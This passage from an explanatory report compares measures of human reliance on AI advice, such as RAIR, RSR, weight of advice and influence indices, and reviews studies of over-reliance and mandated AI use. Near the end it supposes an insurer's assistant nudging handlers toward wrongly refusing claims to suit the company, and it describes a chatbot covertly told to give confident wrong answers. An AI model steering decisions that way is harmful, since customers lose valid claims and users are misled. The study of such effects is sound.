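| Accuracy of final decisions | 81.0% | 80.4% |

For the plain version, accuracy is (560 + 180 + 70) / 1,000 = 81.0%. Handlers end up disagreeing with the assistant on 130 claims (60 where they wrongly refuse to switch and 70 where they rightly hold firm), so they agree on the other 870. With Raees and Papangelis's formula, the insurer would calculate over-reliance for the plain version as 70 / 380 = 18.4% instead of 65.0%.

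The confident version raises agreement by almost 8 points and lowers accuracy. Handlers accept 36 more useful corrections, but they also abandon 42 more right answers on the assistant's advice, so they settle 6 fewer claims correctly.

The insurer wouldn't notice the 0.6-point fall in accuracy, because with 1,000 claims per version the margin of error on the difference is about 3.5 points. The drop in RSR from 50% to 20% is much larger than its margin of about 11 points. A team that tracked only accuracy would conclude that the explanations had made no difference, even though handlers caught 28 of the assistant's mistakes instead of 70.

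Readers couldn't tell from RAIR and RSR alone that accuracy had fallen either, because the two rates leave out how often each situation occurs. Suppose only the assistant was right on 300 claims and only the handler was right on 80. The same changes in RAIR and RSR would then add 45 corrections and lose 24 right answers, so the confident version would lead to 21 more right answers overall. Researchers who report the two rates should also report the counts behind them.

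The example also shows a weakness in the target that Schemmer and colleagues set for appropriate reliance. People meet it when they do better with the AI than they or the AI would alone. Both versions pass this test, with 810 and 804 right decisions against the assistant's 800. Yet handlers using the confident version give up four out of five of their own right answers when the assistant disputes them.

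### Relying too much, or on the wrong advice

Someone can follow wrong advice for good reasons. If a claims handler knows that the assistant is right on 95% of windscreen claims and can't tell which ones it gets wrong, she should follow it every time. The usual definition still counts the other 5% as over-reliance.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) rejects that definition, partly because it leads to contradictions. Suppose an assistant is right in 80 of 100 cases. A user who follows 72 of its right answers and rejects 3 of its wrong ones makes 75 right decisions. Of the user's 25 mistakes, 17 come from following wrong advice, so a researcher who counts mistakes would conclude that the user relies on the assistant too much. But the user would have made 80 right decisions by always following it, which suggests that they rely on it too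 little.

According to Guo and colleagues, the usual definition mixes up two problems. A user may misjudge how often the assistant is right, or may be unable to tell which answers to accept. Publishing the assistant's accuracy could fix the first problem, while the second may require giving users better information about each case or more reason to study it. The definition also treats every mistake alike, even though it matters little whether users follow the assistant or their own judgment when both are equally likely to be right.

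One definition of reliance is the probability that a user goes with the advice when it differs from their own answer, which is the switch fraction. The benchmark is an imaginary, perfectly rational person who sees the case and both answers and picks one. Users over-rely if they switch more often than this person would, and under-rely if they switch less often.

The framework then compares four scores:

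- **The baseline** is the score from always following whichever of the two is right more often. In the insurer's example, that means always following the assistant, for 800 right decisions.
- **The ceiling** is the rational person's score. If handlers could tell the cases apart perfectly, it would be 560 + 240 + 140 = 940, since nobody has the right answer to the other 60.
- **The best score at the users' own switching rate** is what a rational person would achieve if they had to switch exactly as often as the real users did.
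- **The actual score** is the number that users got right.

Guo and colleagues divide the gap between the ceiling and the users' actual score into two losses. Reliance loss comes from accepting advice too often or too rarely. It is the ceiling minus the best score possible at the users' own rate of accepting advice. The rest of the gap is discrimination loss, which comes from accepting advice in the wrong cases.

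With the plain version, handlers changed their answers on 180 + 70 = 250 claims. A rational person should change 240. If that person had to change 250, they would follow all the useful corrections and give up only 10 right answers, scoring 930. With the confident version, handlers changed their answers on 216 + 112 = 328 claims. A rational person who had to change that many would give up 88 right answers and score 852.

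| | Plain version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 940 | 940 |
| Best score at the handlers' switching rate | 930 | 852 |
| Actual score | 810 | 804 |
| Reliance loss | 10 | 88 |
| Discrimination loss | 120 | 48 |

To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the difference between the ceiling and the baseline, which is 140 claims here. The plain version has a reliance loss of 7% and a discrimination loss of 86%, compared with 63% and 34% for the confident version.

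Handlers using the plain version switch about as often as they should, but on the wrong claims. Telling them to trust the assistant more, or to trust it less, would achieve very little. The insurer should instead help them recognise the claims that the assistant handles badly. With the confident version, the insurer would first need to stop handlers from deferring to the assistant so often.

Handlers were worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones with the confident version, even though their discrimination loss was lower. With the plain version, they switched to 75% of right corrections and 50% of wrong ones, a gap of 25 points. With the confident version, the gap was 10 points. A lower discrimination loss doesn't necessarily mean better judgment. Someone who always follows the assistant has no discrimination loss, because they have no choices left to get wrong.

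### How high is the ceiling?

The ceiling of 940 is generous because real handlers can't know in advance which claims the assistant will get wrong. Guo and colleagues describe the same problem in experimental data. If each case is unique, a computer that looks for the best choice in every case will learn the answers, and the ceiling will be higher than anyone could reach on new cases. They therefore also calculate a cautious ceiling by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group, after checking that the result holds for cases they set aside.

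Suppose handlers can only sort the 380 disputed claims into 200 routine ones, where the assistant is right on 170, and 180 unusual ones, where the handler is right on 110. Their best policy is to follow the assistant on routine claims and their own judgement on unusual ones, which gives 560 + 170 + 110 = 840 right decisions. Handlers using the plain version fall 30 claims short of that ceiling, instead of 130. About 11 of the 30 are reliance loss and 19 are discrimination loss. The insurer therefore needs some idea of what its handlers could have known before it can judge how badly they are doing.

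Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments and explained the results differently from the original researchers. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that always following it would have beaten almost every result observed. People had very little to add, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together.

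In another study, by Bansal and colleagues, participants answered questions from a law school admission test with an AI of about the same ability. Together they did better than either would have alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped more because they made people over-rely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this hurt their performance only a little. Misjudging which questions to follow it on hurt far more, which suggests that explanations should help people spot the AI's likely errors rather than change how much they trust it in general.

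The framework has limits. It assumes that users choose either their own answer or the assistant's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle somewhere in between. Researchers use the weight of advice for those instead. Discrimination loss also has two possible causes, since users may misjudge the assistant or themselves. Guo and colleagues accept that a change meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other too.

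### Does asking for a first answer change the result?

The switch fraction, RAIR, RSR and the Guo framework all depend on an answer given before the advice is seen, and people may cling to that answer. Partly for this reason, *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on decisions where people see the advice from the start. The doctors who kept 72% of their disputed diagnoses had all written them down before seeing the advice, so the procedure may explain some of their reluctance to switch.

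In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, Fogliato and colleagues tested this directly. They asked people to assess whether defendants would be re-arrested, and showed some of them the AI's assessment from the start and others only after they had given their own. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. In the reanalysis, people who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people's overall reliance on the AI closer to the right level without helping them choose when to rely on it.

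If that holds elsewhere, a study that asks for first answers will make users look better calibrated than they are in a product that doesn't. The effect is uncertain, but a company can estimate it for its own users. The insurer could ask a random half of its handlers for a first decision and show the rest the recommendation immediately. If both groups have similar agreement and accuracy, asking first probably hasn't distorted the results much. If they differ, the insurer knows roughly how far to discount its RAIR and RSR, and may also have found an easy way to improve decisions.

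### When the advice comes at once

Without a first answer, only four outcomes remain. Schoeffer and colleagues build their measures from these. In the insurer's example they would be:

| | Plain version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 740 | 776 |
| Followed wrong advice | 130 | 172 |
| Rejected wrong advice | 70 | 28 |
| Rejected right advice | 60 | 24 |

The insurer can still calculate agreement, accuracy, over-reliance and under-reliance from this table, but not RAIR or RSR. The 740 claims in the first row combine 560 that handlers would have got right anyway with 180 that the assistant corrected, and the table doesn't separate them.

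Schoeffer and colleagues show that how often handlers agree with an assistant limits how accurate their final decisions can be. If the assistant is right 80% of the time and handlers agree with it 94.8% of the time, their accuracy must be between 74.8% and 85.2%. At 87.0% agreement, the range is 67.0% to 93.0%. The upper limits match the scores of 852 and 930 in the Guo analysis, because both assume that handlers choose perfectly which advice to follow at a fixed level of agreement. If handlers agreed with this assistant less than 60% of the time, they would certainly do worse than the assistant alone.

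Greater accuracy doesn't prove better judgement either. If handlers rejected recommendations at random, their expected accuracy would rise from 72.2% at the lower level of agreement to 76.9% at the higher one, because the assistant is usually right.

Schoeffer and colleagues measure judgement separately with a quality score, which runs from 0 when the actual accuracy is at the bottom of the possible range to 1 when it is at the top. When users agree with the assistant more often than it is right, as here, the score equals the share of their rejections that were correct. The score is 70 / 130 = 0.54 for the plain version and 28 / 52 = 0.54 for the confident one.

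The score is identical even though handlers catch 70 of the 200 wrong recommendations with the plain version and only 28 with the confident version. It measures how good their rejections are, not how many errors they let through. The insurer would also need to report over-reliance to see that handlers had become much less likely to object.

### When the assistant writes a draft

These measures fit tasks where the user accepts or rejects a recommendation. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly tested them on classification tasks, and that text from generative AI often has no single right version. Users can keep one paragraph of a draft, rewrite the next and take only an idea from a third. The same draft may be more useful to one person than to another.

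Parts of a draft can still be right or wrong. Suppose a handler asks the assistant to draft a letter explaining why the insurer refused a claim, and an expert finds 12 factual statements in it. Ten are right, but one misquotes a policy clause and another gives the wrong deadline for an appeal. The handler corrects the deadline, deletes one of the right statements and sends the rest. She followed nine right statements and one wrong one, and rejected one of each. With enough letters, the insurer could calculate over-reliance and under-reliance for statements much as it does for claims.

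The count would miss important omissions. If the draft never mentions that the customer can appeal, the handler has no statement to accept or reject. A handler who doesn't notice the gap has still relied on the assistant, but the count wouldn't include it. A misquoted clause may also harm the customer far more than a wrong reference number, so the insurer would have to weight errors by the harm they could do.

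For RAIR and RSR, the insurer could ask handlers to note the reasons they would give before they see the draft, then compare these with the reasons in the final letter. Tone and structure have no right answer. The insurer could ask reviewers to rate finished letters without telling them which ones the assistant drafted, but that would measure the quality of the letters, not whether handlers had relied on the assistant appropriately.

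## Measuring how far the assistant changes beliefs and decisions

A user and an assistant that are both usually right will agree on most decisions even if the assistant changes none of them. In one study that Campagner and colleagues analysed, radiologists got 79% of knee scans right on their own and then saw advice from a simulated AI that got 80% right. If the radiologists' mistakes were independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with it on about 67% of scans without seeing its advice (0.79 × 0.80 for both being right, plus 0.21 × 0.20 for both being wrong). After seeing the advice, they agreed with it on 71%.

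To measure influence, researchers have to estimate what the user would have concluded without the assistant. They can ask each user for an answer before and after the advice, which shows which decisions changed. Or they can give the assistant to a random half of the participants and compare the two halves. Comparing groups avoids the risk that people stick to their first answer, but it shows only the average effect. If an assistant raises ten estimates and lowers ten others, the average may not change.

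### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, researchers measure how much users change their estimate after seeing the assistant's. Suppose a claims handler expects repairs for water damage in a house to cost £40,000. The assistant estimates £60,000, and she settles on £55,000.

Weight of advice = |final − first| / |advice − first| = |55 − 40| / |60 − 40| = 15 / 20 = 0.75

The weight a user gives to advice is how far they move from their first estimate towards the advice, as a fraction of the distance between the two. A weight of 0 means that the user ignored the advice, 0.5 means that they split the difference, and 1 means that they adopted it. A user who moves three quarters of the way gives the advice a weight of 0.75. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites earlier research in which people typically moved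 only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice, although averaging the two estimates would have been more accurate.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, because the denominator is zero. Researchers have to leave such cases out, even if the advice made an unsure user certain. When the advice is close to the first answer, the formula can give extreme values. If the handler starts at £58,000, sees £60,000 and ends at £64,000, her weight of advice is 6 / 2 = 3, and a few cases like that can distort an average over dozens of claims.

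Users can also overshoot the advice. If the handler goes from £40,000 to £70,000, perhaps because the advice reminded her that the family will need somewhere to stay, her weight is 1.5. If she reacts against the advice and drops to £30,000, the formula gives 0.5, the same as if she had moved halfway towards the advice, to £50,000. Campagner and colleagues write that a negative weight shows that the user discarded the advice, but their printed formula uses absolute values and can't produce one. Leaving out the absolute values solves this, since the drop to £30,000 then scores −0.5. It is also sensible to report the median and count overshoots separately.

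An average weight of 0.5 may mean that every user moved halfway towards the assistant's answer, or that half the users copied it and the other half ignored it. These cases call for different responses, so the spread of the weights matters as much as their average. The weight also doesn't show whether moving made the estimate more accurate. If the repair turns out to cost £45,000, the handler's estimate was £5,000 out before the advice and £10,000 out after it.

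In yes-or-no decisions, a user who initially disagrees with the assistant either switches to its answer or doesn't. Each disagreement therefore scores 1 or 0, and the average weight is the fraction of disagreements in which the user switched.

### Indices for yes-or-no decisions

Campagner and colleagues base their framework for such decisions on the eight patterns of right and wrong answers. Their **influence index** is the agreement between the user's final answers and the AI's, minus the same measure for the user's first answers, with both adjusted for the agreement expected by chance.

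If the insurer's handlers and both versions of its assistant each choose to pay about half of the claims, handlers and assistant would agree 50% of the time by chance. The handlers' first decisions match the assistant's on 62% of claims, which is 12 points above chance out of a possible 50, or 0.24. With the plain version, final agreement is 87%, or 0.74 after the same adjustment, so the influence index is 0.74 − 0.24 = 0.50. With the confident version, the index is 0.66.

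The confident version therefore has more influence, although handlers settled slightly fewer claims correctly with it. The index counts every move towards the assistant, good or bad. The framework separates the two with **deference orientation**, which is the number of switches to right advice minus the number of switches to wrong advice, divided by all the changes users made. It is (180 − 70) / 250 = 0.44 for the plain version and (216 − 112) / 328 = 0.32 for the confident one, so a smaller share of the confident version's influence was beneficial.

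Two more indices describe how users go wrong. **Automation bias** compares the odds that a user gives up a right answer for wrong advice with the odds that they keep it. **Self-anchoring bias** compares the odds that a user rejects a correction they needed with the odds that they accept it. With N for the number of all cases, and the same pattern codes as in RAIR and RSR:

Automation bias = [N100 / (N − N100)] / [N101 / (N − N101)]

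Self-anchoring bias = [N010 / (N − N010)] / [N011 / (N − N011)]

Values well above 1 indicate a bias.

| | Plain version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| Influence index | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Deference orientation | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Automation bias | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 0.29 | 0.09 |

The bias indices add little to RSR and RAIR. With the confident version, handlers gave up 112 right answers and kept 28, a ratio of 4, and the more elaborate calculation gives 4.4. The precision of the index still depends on these 140 cases. Campagner and colleagues argue that it allows more precise estimates than RSR because it uses all the cases, but most of them contain no information about how people handle wrong advice.

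### Four studies of clinicians

Campagner and colleagues applied the framework to the same medical experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, counting the three endoscopy experiments as one. They report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the four samples they describe add up to 314 people.

| | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray | ECG (heart traces) | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
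| Clinicians | 12 | 7 | 21 | 274 |
| Cases | 120 | 12 | 20 | up to 90 |
| Accuracy of the AI | 80% | 78% | 70% | 80% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 71% | 72% | 79% | 81% |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Automation bias | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Self-anchoring bias | 6.94 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.90 |

The MRI and X-ray studies best show why agreement is a poor measure of influence. Clinicians' final answers agreed with the AI almost equally often in both, but the X-ray study had the highest influence index of the four studies and the MRI study had the lowest. Automation bias was well below 1 in all four, so clinicians usually kept their correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

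Averages also hid large differences between people. When the AI gave a diagnosis without an explanation, novices reading heart traces changed their minds in about one case in four, always to match the AI, while experts did so in fewer than one in ten. A developer who reports a single influence figure for all users could miss that the assistant often changes beginners' decisions but rarely anyone else's.

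The exact values are less certain. The 0.27 is based on 84 decisions, from seven orthopaedists who each read 12 X-rays. The MRI figure of zero is hard to reconcile with the paper's breakdown, in which every subgroup of radiologists has an index between 0.03 and 0.18.

Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make the radiologists, who had a high self-anchoring score of 6.94, more aware of what the AI can do. But the AI was hardly more accurate than they were. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, it was right in only about 52% of their disagreements, so a radiologist who always followed it would have gained almost no accuracy. Keeping their own answers made the radiologists less accurate only to the extent that they could have recognised when the AI was right.

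The framework also includes a score called **appropriate influence**, which compares how often users relied on the AI appropriately with how often they would have done so by chance. It was negative in three of the four studies and −0.59 for the MRI scans. Cabitza and colleagues found that the AI's advice raised the radiologists' accuracy by about 1 point, although the score seems to imply that they did much worse than if they had ignored the advice.

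The score's treatment of confidence probably explains part of the contradiction. As in Cabitza and colleagues' single score, a clinician's right answer that the AI confirms counts only if the clinician becomes more confident. The chance model assumes that confidence always changes, rising in half of cases and falling in the rest, so real clinicians who leave their rating unchanged can easily score below chance. The two papers also report conflicting rates of appropriate reliance on the AI for heart traces, 52% in one and 17% in the other. For now, a developer is better off using the influence index and plain counts of beneficial and detrimental switches.

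### Influence on confidence

Advice can change how sure people are without changing their answer. Someone who is surer of a diagnosis may skip a further test or argue harder with a colleague, so confidence is worth measuring before and after the advice. Cabitza and colleagues found that AI advice raised clinicians' confidence by about 3 points on a 100-point scale and their accuracy by about 3.5 points.

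Participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy in three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, introduced the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants attempted seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

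In the first experiment, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions made the chatbot confidently give the tempting wrong answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random. Those with access to the chatbot opened it for a little over half of the puzzles.

| | Share of puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
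| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Participants who consulted the chatbot gave its answer 93% of the time when it was right and 80% of the time when it was wrong. The 80% measures agreement, which overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got 54% of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by choosing the same tempting answer, so many who agreed with the chatbot would have made that mistake anyway. Comparing people who had access to the chatbot with people who worked alone gives a better estimate of its influence. Access to a wrong chatbot lowered the share of puzzles solved by 14.3 points. If the chatbot had no effect on people who didn't open it, we can divide that drop by the share who did, which gives a drop of about 14.3 / 0.528 = 27 points among those who opened it.

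How well the experiment's results apply to ordinary use also depends on the chatbot's error rate. With a chatbot that was wrong half of the time, participants solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. If they had behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would have helped on average until it was wrong on about 64% of the puzzles. The experiment shows that people catch few of an assistant's errors, but how much harm this does depends on how often the assistant is wrong. Seven puzzles can't establish the researchers' larger claim, reported by Wharton Executive Education (2026), that AI now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do.

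Participants with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it. Their confidence was 12 points higher, but their accuracy was only about 5 points higher. In the third experiment, which asked about confidence after every puzzle, participants were equally confident whether the chatbot had been right or wrong, so they had apparently adopted its certainty as well as its answers.

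Shaw and Nave also tested whether payment and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants in the third experiment earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20% in the control group, and also followed right advice slightly more often. They received the money and feedback together, so it's unclear which helped. A team that wants to reduce detrimental influence could try both, and feedback is probably cheaper.

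### When people stop saying "I don't know"

The eight patterns assume that the user always answers. In real work, people can also decline to answer, pass the case to someone else or look for more information, and an assistant may change how often they do each of these.

Marcoccia and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 3,132 participants. Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely describe online, so that a language model would tend to make up an answer. Participants in the AI groups could ask the model Step 3.5 Flash, which was wrong almost every time.

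In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately showed participants only wrong AI answers. They had recorded three for each question and showed one at random to anyone who asked for help. People without the AI said "I don't know" or left a question blank 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could ask the AI.

The third experiment added confidence ratings. These figures are for participants who had no money at stake:

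| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | 29.6 | 75.9 |

Without the AI, people's average confidence was close to the percentage of questions they got right, but with it, their confidence was about 66 points too high. The fall in "I don't know" answers explains little of this. Even if everyone who declined to answer had reported zero confidence, average confidence for the other answers in the group without AI would have been only about 36.

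Participants who could use the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

People asked the AI less often when they earned 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one, but they still rarely declined to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does at the top of many search results. When no money was at stake, the share of "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%, so the effect doesn't depend on people choosing to ask.

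Participants could not have known that the AI was nearly always wrong, and answering more questions would be sensible with a reliable assistant. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as large when the advice is usually right. They also tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, which failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The fall from 44% to 3% therefore shows how readily people set aside doubt when given a plausible answer, in a setting where every such answer was wrong.

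Asking participants to rate their confidence also affected how often they declined to answer. Those without the AI declined only 17% of the time when they had to give a rating, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that asking for a rating encouraged guessing. A team that wants to measure both confidence and how often users decline to answer may need to use different users for each.

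A company can look for the same effect in its own work. Suppose the insurer's handlers refer 12% of claims to a senior colleague when they work without the assistant, and 4% when they work with it. The drop saves money if handlers now settle the other 8% correctly, but it is a serious problem if they are accepting the assistant's confident guesses on difficult claims that needed a second person. To find out which is happening, the insurer would need an expert to decide a sample of those claims again.

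### What people do weeks later

A user may change their answer during a conversation with an assistant but not act on it afterwards. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, ran a trial to find out whether people act on what an assistant tells them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which 2,302 people in the UK each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies and interests.

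Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. In the control group, 59.5% said they had followed any suggestions that had come up in their chat. About 95% of participants returned for the follow-up, so dropouts can't explain much of the difference.

The 75.6% measures follow-through, which is again a kind of agreement. Someone whom the chatbot told to take up running may have already decided to do so. The control group doesn't solve this, because its members received advice on a different subject. Its high figure does suggest that people readily say they followed a chatbot's suggestions, whatever the topic. To estimate influence, researchers could ask people before the conversation what they planned to do, or give both groups the same list of actions afterwards and compare how many each group had taken. Records of appointments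 or job applications would be more convincing than people's own reports.

Firmer evidence comes from comparing two random halves of the advice conversations. In one half, the chatbot had access to the participant's background and answers to earlier questions. Follow-through was 77.7% with that access and 73.6% without it. The difference is small, but the personal information probably caused it, because people in both groups discussed the same kinds of problem.

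Among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. That advice seems to have been mostly safe. A filter removed harmful messages during the conversations, and a later review found that without it, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply.

The trial detected no benefit from following the advice. People who had discussed a problem felt somewhat worse for a time, and weeks later their well-being was no different from that of people who had chatted about hobbies. Both groups had talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the conversation itself helped either group. One 20-minute session also reveals little about people who ask an assistant for advice every day. Still, the result gives developers a reason not to assume that people who follow an assistant's advice benefit from it.

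### Influence and persuasion

Campagner and colleagues use "persuasion" only for systems that someone designs to move people towards a chosen view, and "influence" for any effect on a decision, intended or not. The researchers in the flood-barrier experiment instructed their chatbot to argue that the experts exaggerated, so it was persuading. The film-question AI had no position to promote, but it still influenced what people were willing to claim they knew.

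Persuasion studies can show how far a model can move people when someone wants it to, and what makes it more effective. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, for example, tested how persuasive 19 models were on over 700 political issues, in three experiments with more than 76,000 participants. Such studies don't measure how much the same model changes the views of people who ask it an ordinary question. A highly persuasive model might have little influence in a product where it only formats documents, while a model that persuades poorly could influence millions of decisions by supplying the first answer people see.

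The measures don't distinguish between the two. A claims handler who switches from "pay" to "refuse" adds the same amount to Campagner and colleagues' influence index whether the assistant was giving its best estimate or trying to save the insurer money. Campagner and colleagues describe the index as a measure of how persuasive the AI is, although they draw the distinction themselves.

The insurer could count how many of the harmful switches, where handlers changed their decision to follow wrong advice, went from "pay" to "refuse" and how many went the other way. If 60 of the plain version's 70 harmful switches went towards refusing, the assistant would be pushing handlers in the direction that suits the company. A skewed set of training cases could produce the same pattern by accident, so someone would still have to read the assistant's instructions and find out what its developers rewarded.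 Customers whose claims were wrongly refused would lose out in either case.

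## Telling trust apart from habit, pressure and convenience

When a claims handler clicks "accept" on an AI assistant's recommendation, the insurer's log records the same click whether she weighed the recommendation and agreed or was in a hurry. If she was in a hurry, she was complying, and she may accept recommendations less readily once her workload eases. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists reasons besides trust that people rely on AI, including saving time, reducing workload and avoiding risk.

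Researchers can separate compliance from trust by changing a possible cause of compliance for a random group of users while keeping recommendations equally accurate for everyone. If that group then accepts fewer recommendations than other users, some of its earlier acceptance depended on that cause.

| Why people follow the assistant | What to change for a random group |
|---|---|
| Accepting is the default, or refusing takes more work | Make refusing as easy as accepting |
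| Their employer requires them to use it | Lift the requirement |
| They have nobody else to ask | Offer other help and make consulting the assistant optional |
| They are short of time | Allow more time for each case |
| Checking takes too much effort | Put the evidence next to the answer |
| They don't think a mistake matters much | Raise the stakes on some cases |
| Habit | Change the look of the screen or interrupt the routine |

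Any of these changes can also affect trust. If the insurer drops its AI requirement, some handlers will conclude that management has lost faith in the assistant. Asking both groups the same few questions about trust would help detect this. If their ratings are similar but they accept recommendations at different rates, the difference is more likely due to compliance than to trust.

### An older meaning of compliance

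In research on warning systems, compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means taking no action when none does. If the insurer's assistant flagged suspicious claims, a handler who investigated a flagged claim would be complying, and one who paid an unflagged claim without further checks would be relying. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* explains that researchers define both terms by behaviour alone and don't mean them to imply trust.

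The distinction is useful because a different kind of error affects each response. Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, gave 88 people a flight task with a signalling system that made errors. The rate of false alarms affected only how participants responded to signals, while the rate of missed events affected only how they behaved when the system was silent.

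Papers differ in how they define "reliance" and "compliance". *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* (Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as handing a decision to an AI without seeing its recommendation. A "compliance rate" of 80% can therefore mean several things, and readers have to check each paper's definition before comparing rates.

### Defaults and unequal effort

Suppose the insurer's handlers can accept a recommendation with one click but have to type a reason to refuse it. They accept 70%. The insurer then gives a random half of them a screen with no preselected button, where either decision takes one click, and that half accepts 61%. About 9 of the 70 points came from the unequal effort. The insurer could also equalise the effort by requiring a reason for either decision, but typing a reason may make people think harder, so the test would change two things at once.

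A default can protect people who would otherwise reject good advice, so the drop in acceptance doesn't show that the old screen did harm. The insurer has to measure the default's effect on accuracy separately.

### Required use

Many companies now require staff to use AI. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a survey by AI Resume Builder in which 58% of 1,295 companies required some employees to do so. A vendor's survey is weak evidence for the exact figure, but such requirements are common enough to distort usage statistics.

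In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied how much requiring employees to use an AI assistant increases its use. In March 2025, a large medical-device company in China made an internal assistant available to about 5,000 non-production employees. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required 200 queries a month, with a warning for employees who fell short and a 200-yuan fine for repeat offenders. By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once.

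Many employees seemed to be filling a quota. Of those who used the assistant in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries and 95% submitted no more than 220, with a rush near the end of the month. About 31% of queries repeated one the same employee had already asked that month or had nothing to do with work.

In July, headquarters lowered the target to 100, but announced it in a memo that some branches treated as binding and others as a guideline. Nineteen branches switched immediately, others switched later, and 15 still enforced the old target in December, so the researchers could compare employees under the two targets in the same months. The lower target reduced use by about 29 queries per employee per month, or 30%, and about 26 of the 29 were repeated or off-task. Other work-related queries fell by 2.7, which could be chance, although the data are compatible with a fall of up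 to about 12. Sales rose by 7% among the salespeople whose results the researchers could see.

Nobody assigned the branches at random, but those that switched and those that didn't had similar staff and usage beforehand. The sales result is less certain because it comes from only eight branches. The company also kept a requirement throughout, so the study can't show how many employees would use the assistant if they were free to ignore it. An employer could find out by lifting the requirement for a few months in randomly chosen teams. Choosing whole teams is better than choosing individuals, because colleagues who sit together would talk about their experiences.

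Employees may still feel pressure to use an AI assistant after their employer lifts a rule requiring it. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon told employees that their AI use wouldn't count in performance reviews, but several still worried that managers were watching it. If employees don't believe that use has become optional, the test will underestimate how much of their use came from pressure.

People can also use an assistant under pressure and still judge each answer carefully. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students who also work for their university, 35 of whom used language models. Many kept using tools they had doubts about because they expected to fall behind colleagues if they stopped. They worked to check the output and limit what they delegated, so pressure often didn't determine whether they accepted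 a particular answer. Query counts don't measure acceptance, so a company should measure separately how often people consult the assistant and how often they follow it.

Others have an alternative but find it uncomfortable. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted teaching staff more than AI to give accurate answers, yet often asked the AI because they could do so privately and without being judged. A university could offer a random group of students anonymous access to a human tutor. If those students then asked the AI much less, privacy had been a major reason they relied on it.

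An employer's approval can also replace a user's own judgement. *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) describes employees who sometimes accepted a personnel assistant's answers because they came through an approved company platform, without checking the source or whether they were complete. Those employees trusted the company's approval process rather than the assistant itself. To measure the effect of that approval, the company could show some test participants the same answers without company branding.

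Pressure may distort trust ratings too. TechRadar's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* reports a survey by the firm JobAssist in which 34% of workers said they had avoided giving negative feedback about AI because their leaders encouraged its use. In the same survey, 52% said they had used AI for a task they thought they could finish faster alone. An employer that asks staff to rate the assistant under their own names could therefore see high use and high ratings from people who would rather not have it, so anonymous ratings are safer.

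### Time, effort and stakes

Checking an answer takes effort, and people weigh that effort against what they would gain. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations didn't reduce over-reliance in easy mazes but did in hard ones, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving a hard maze. Participants also over-relied less when explanations were easier to understand and when a right answer earned them more money.

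This reasoning amounts to a simple rule. It is worth checking an answer when

p × L > c

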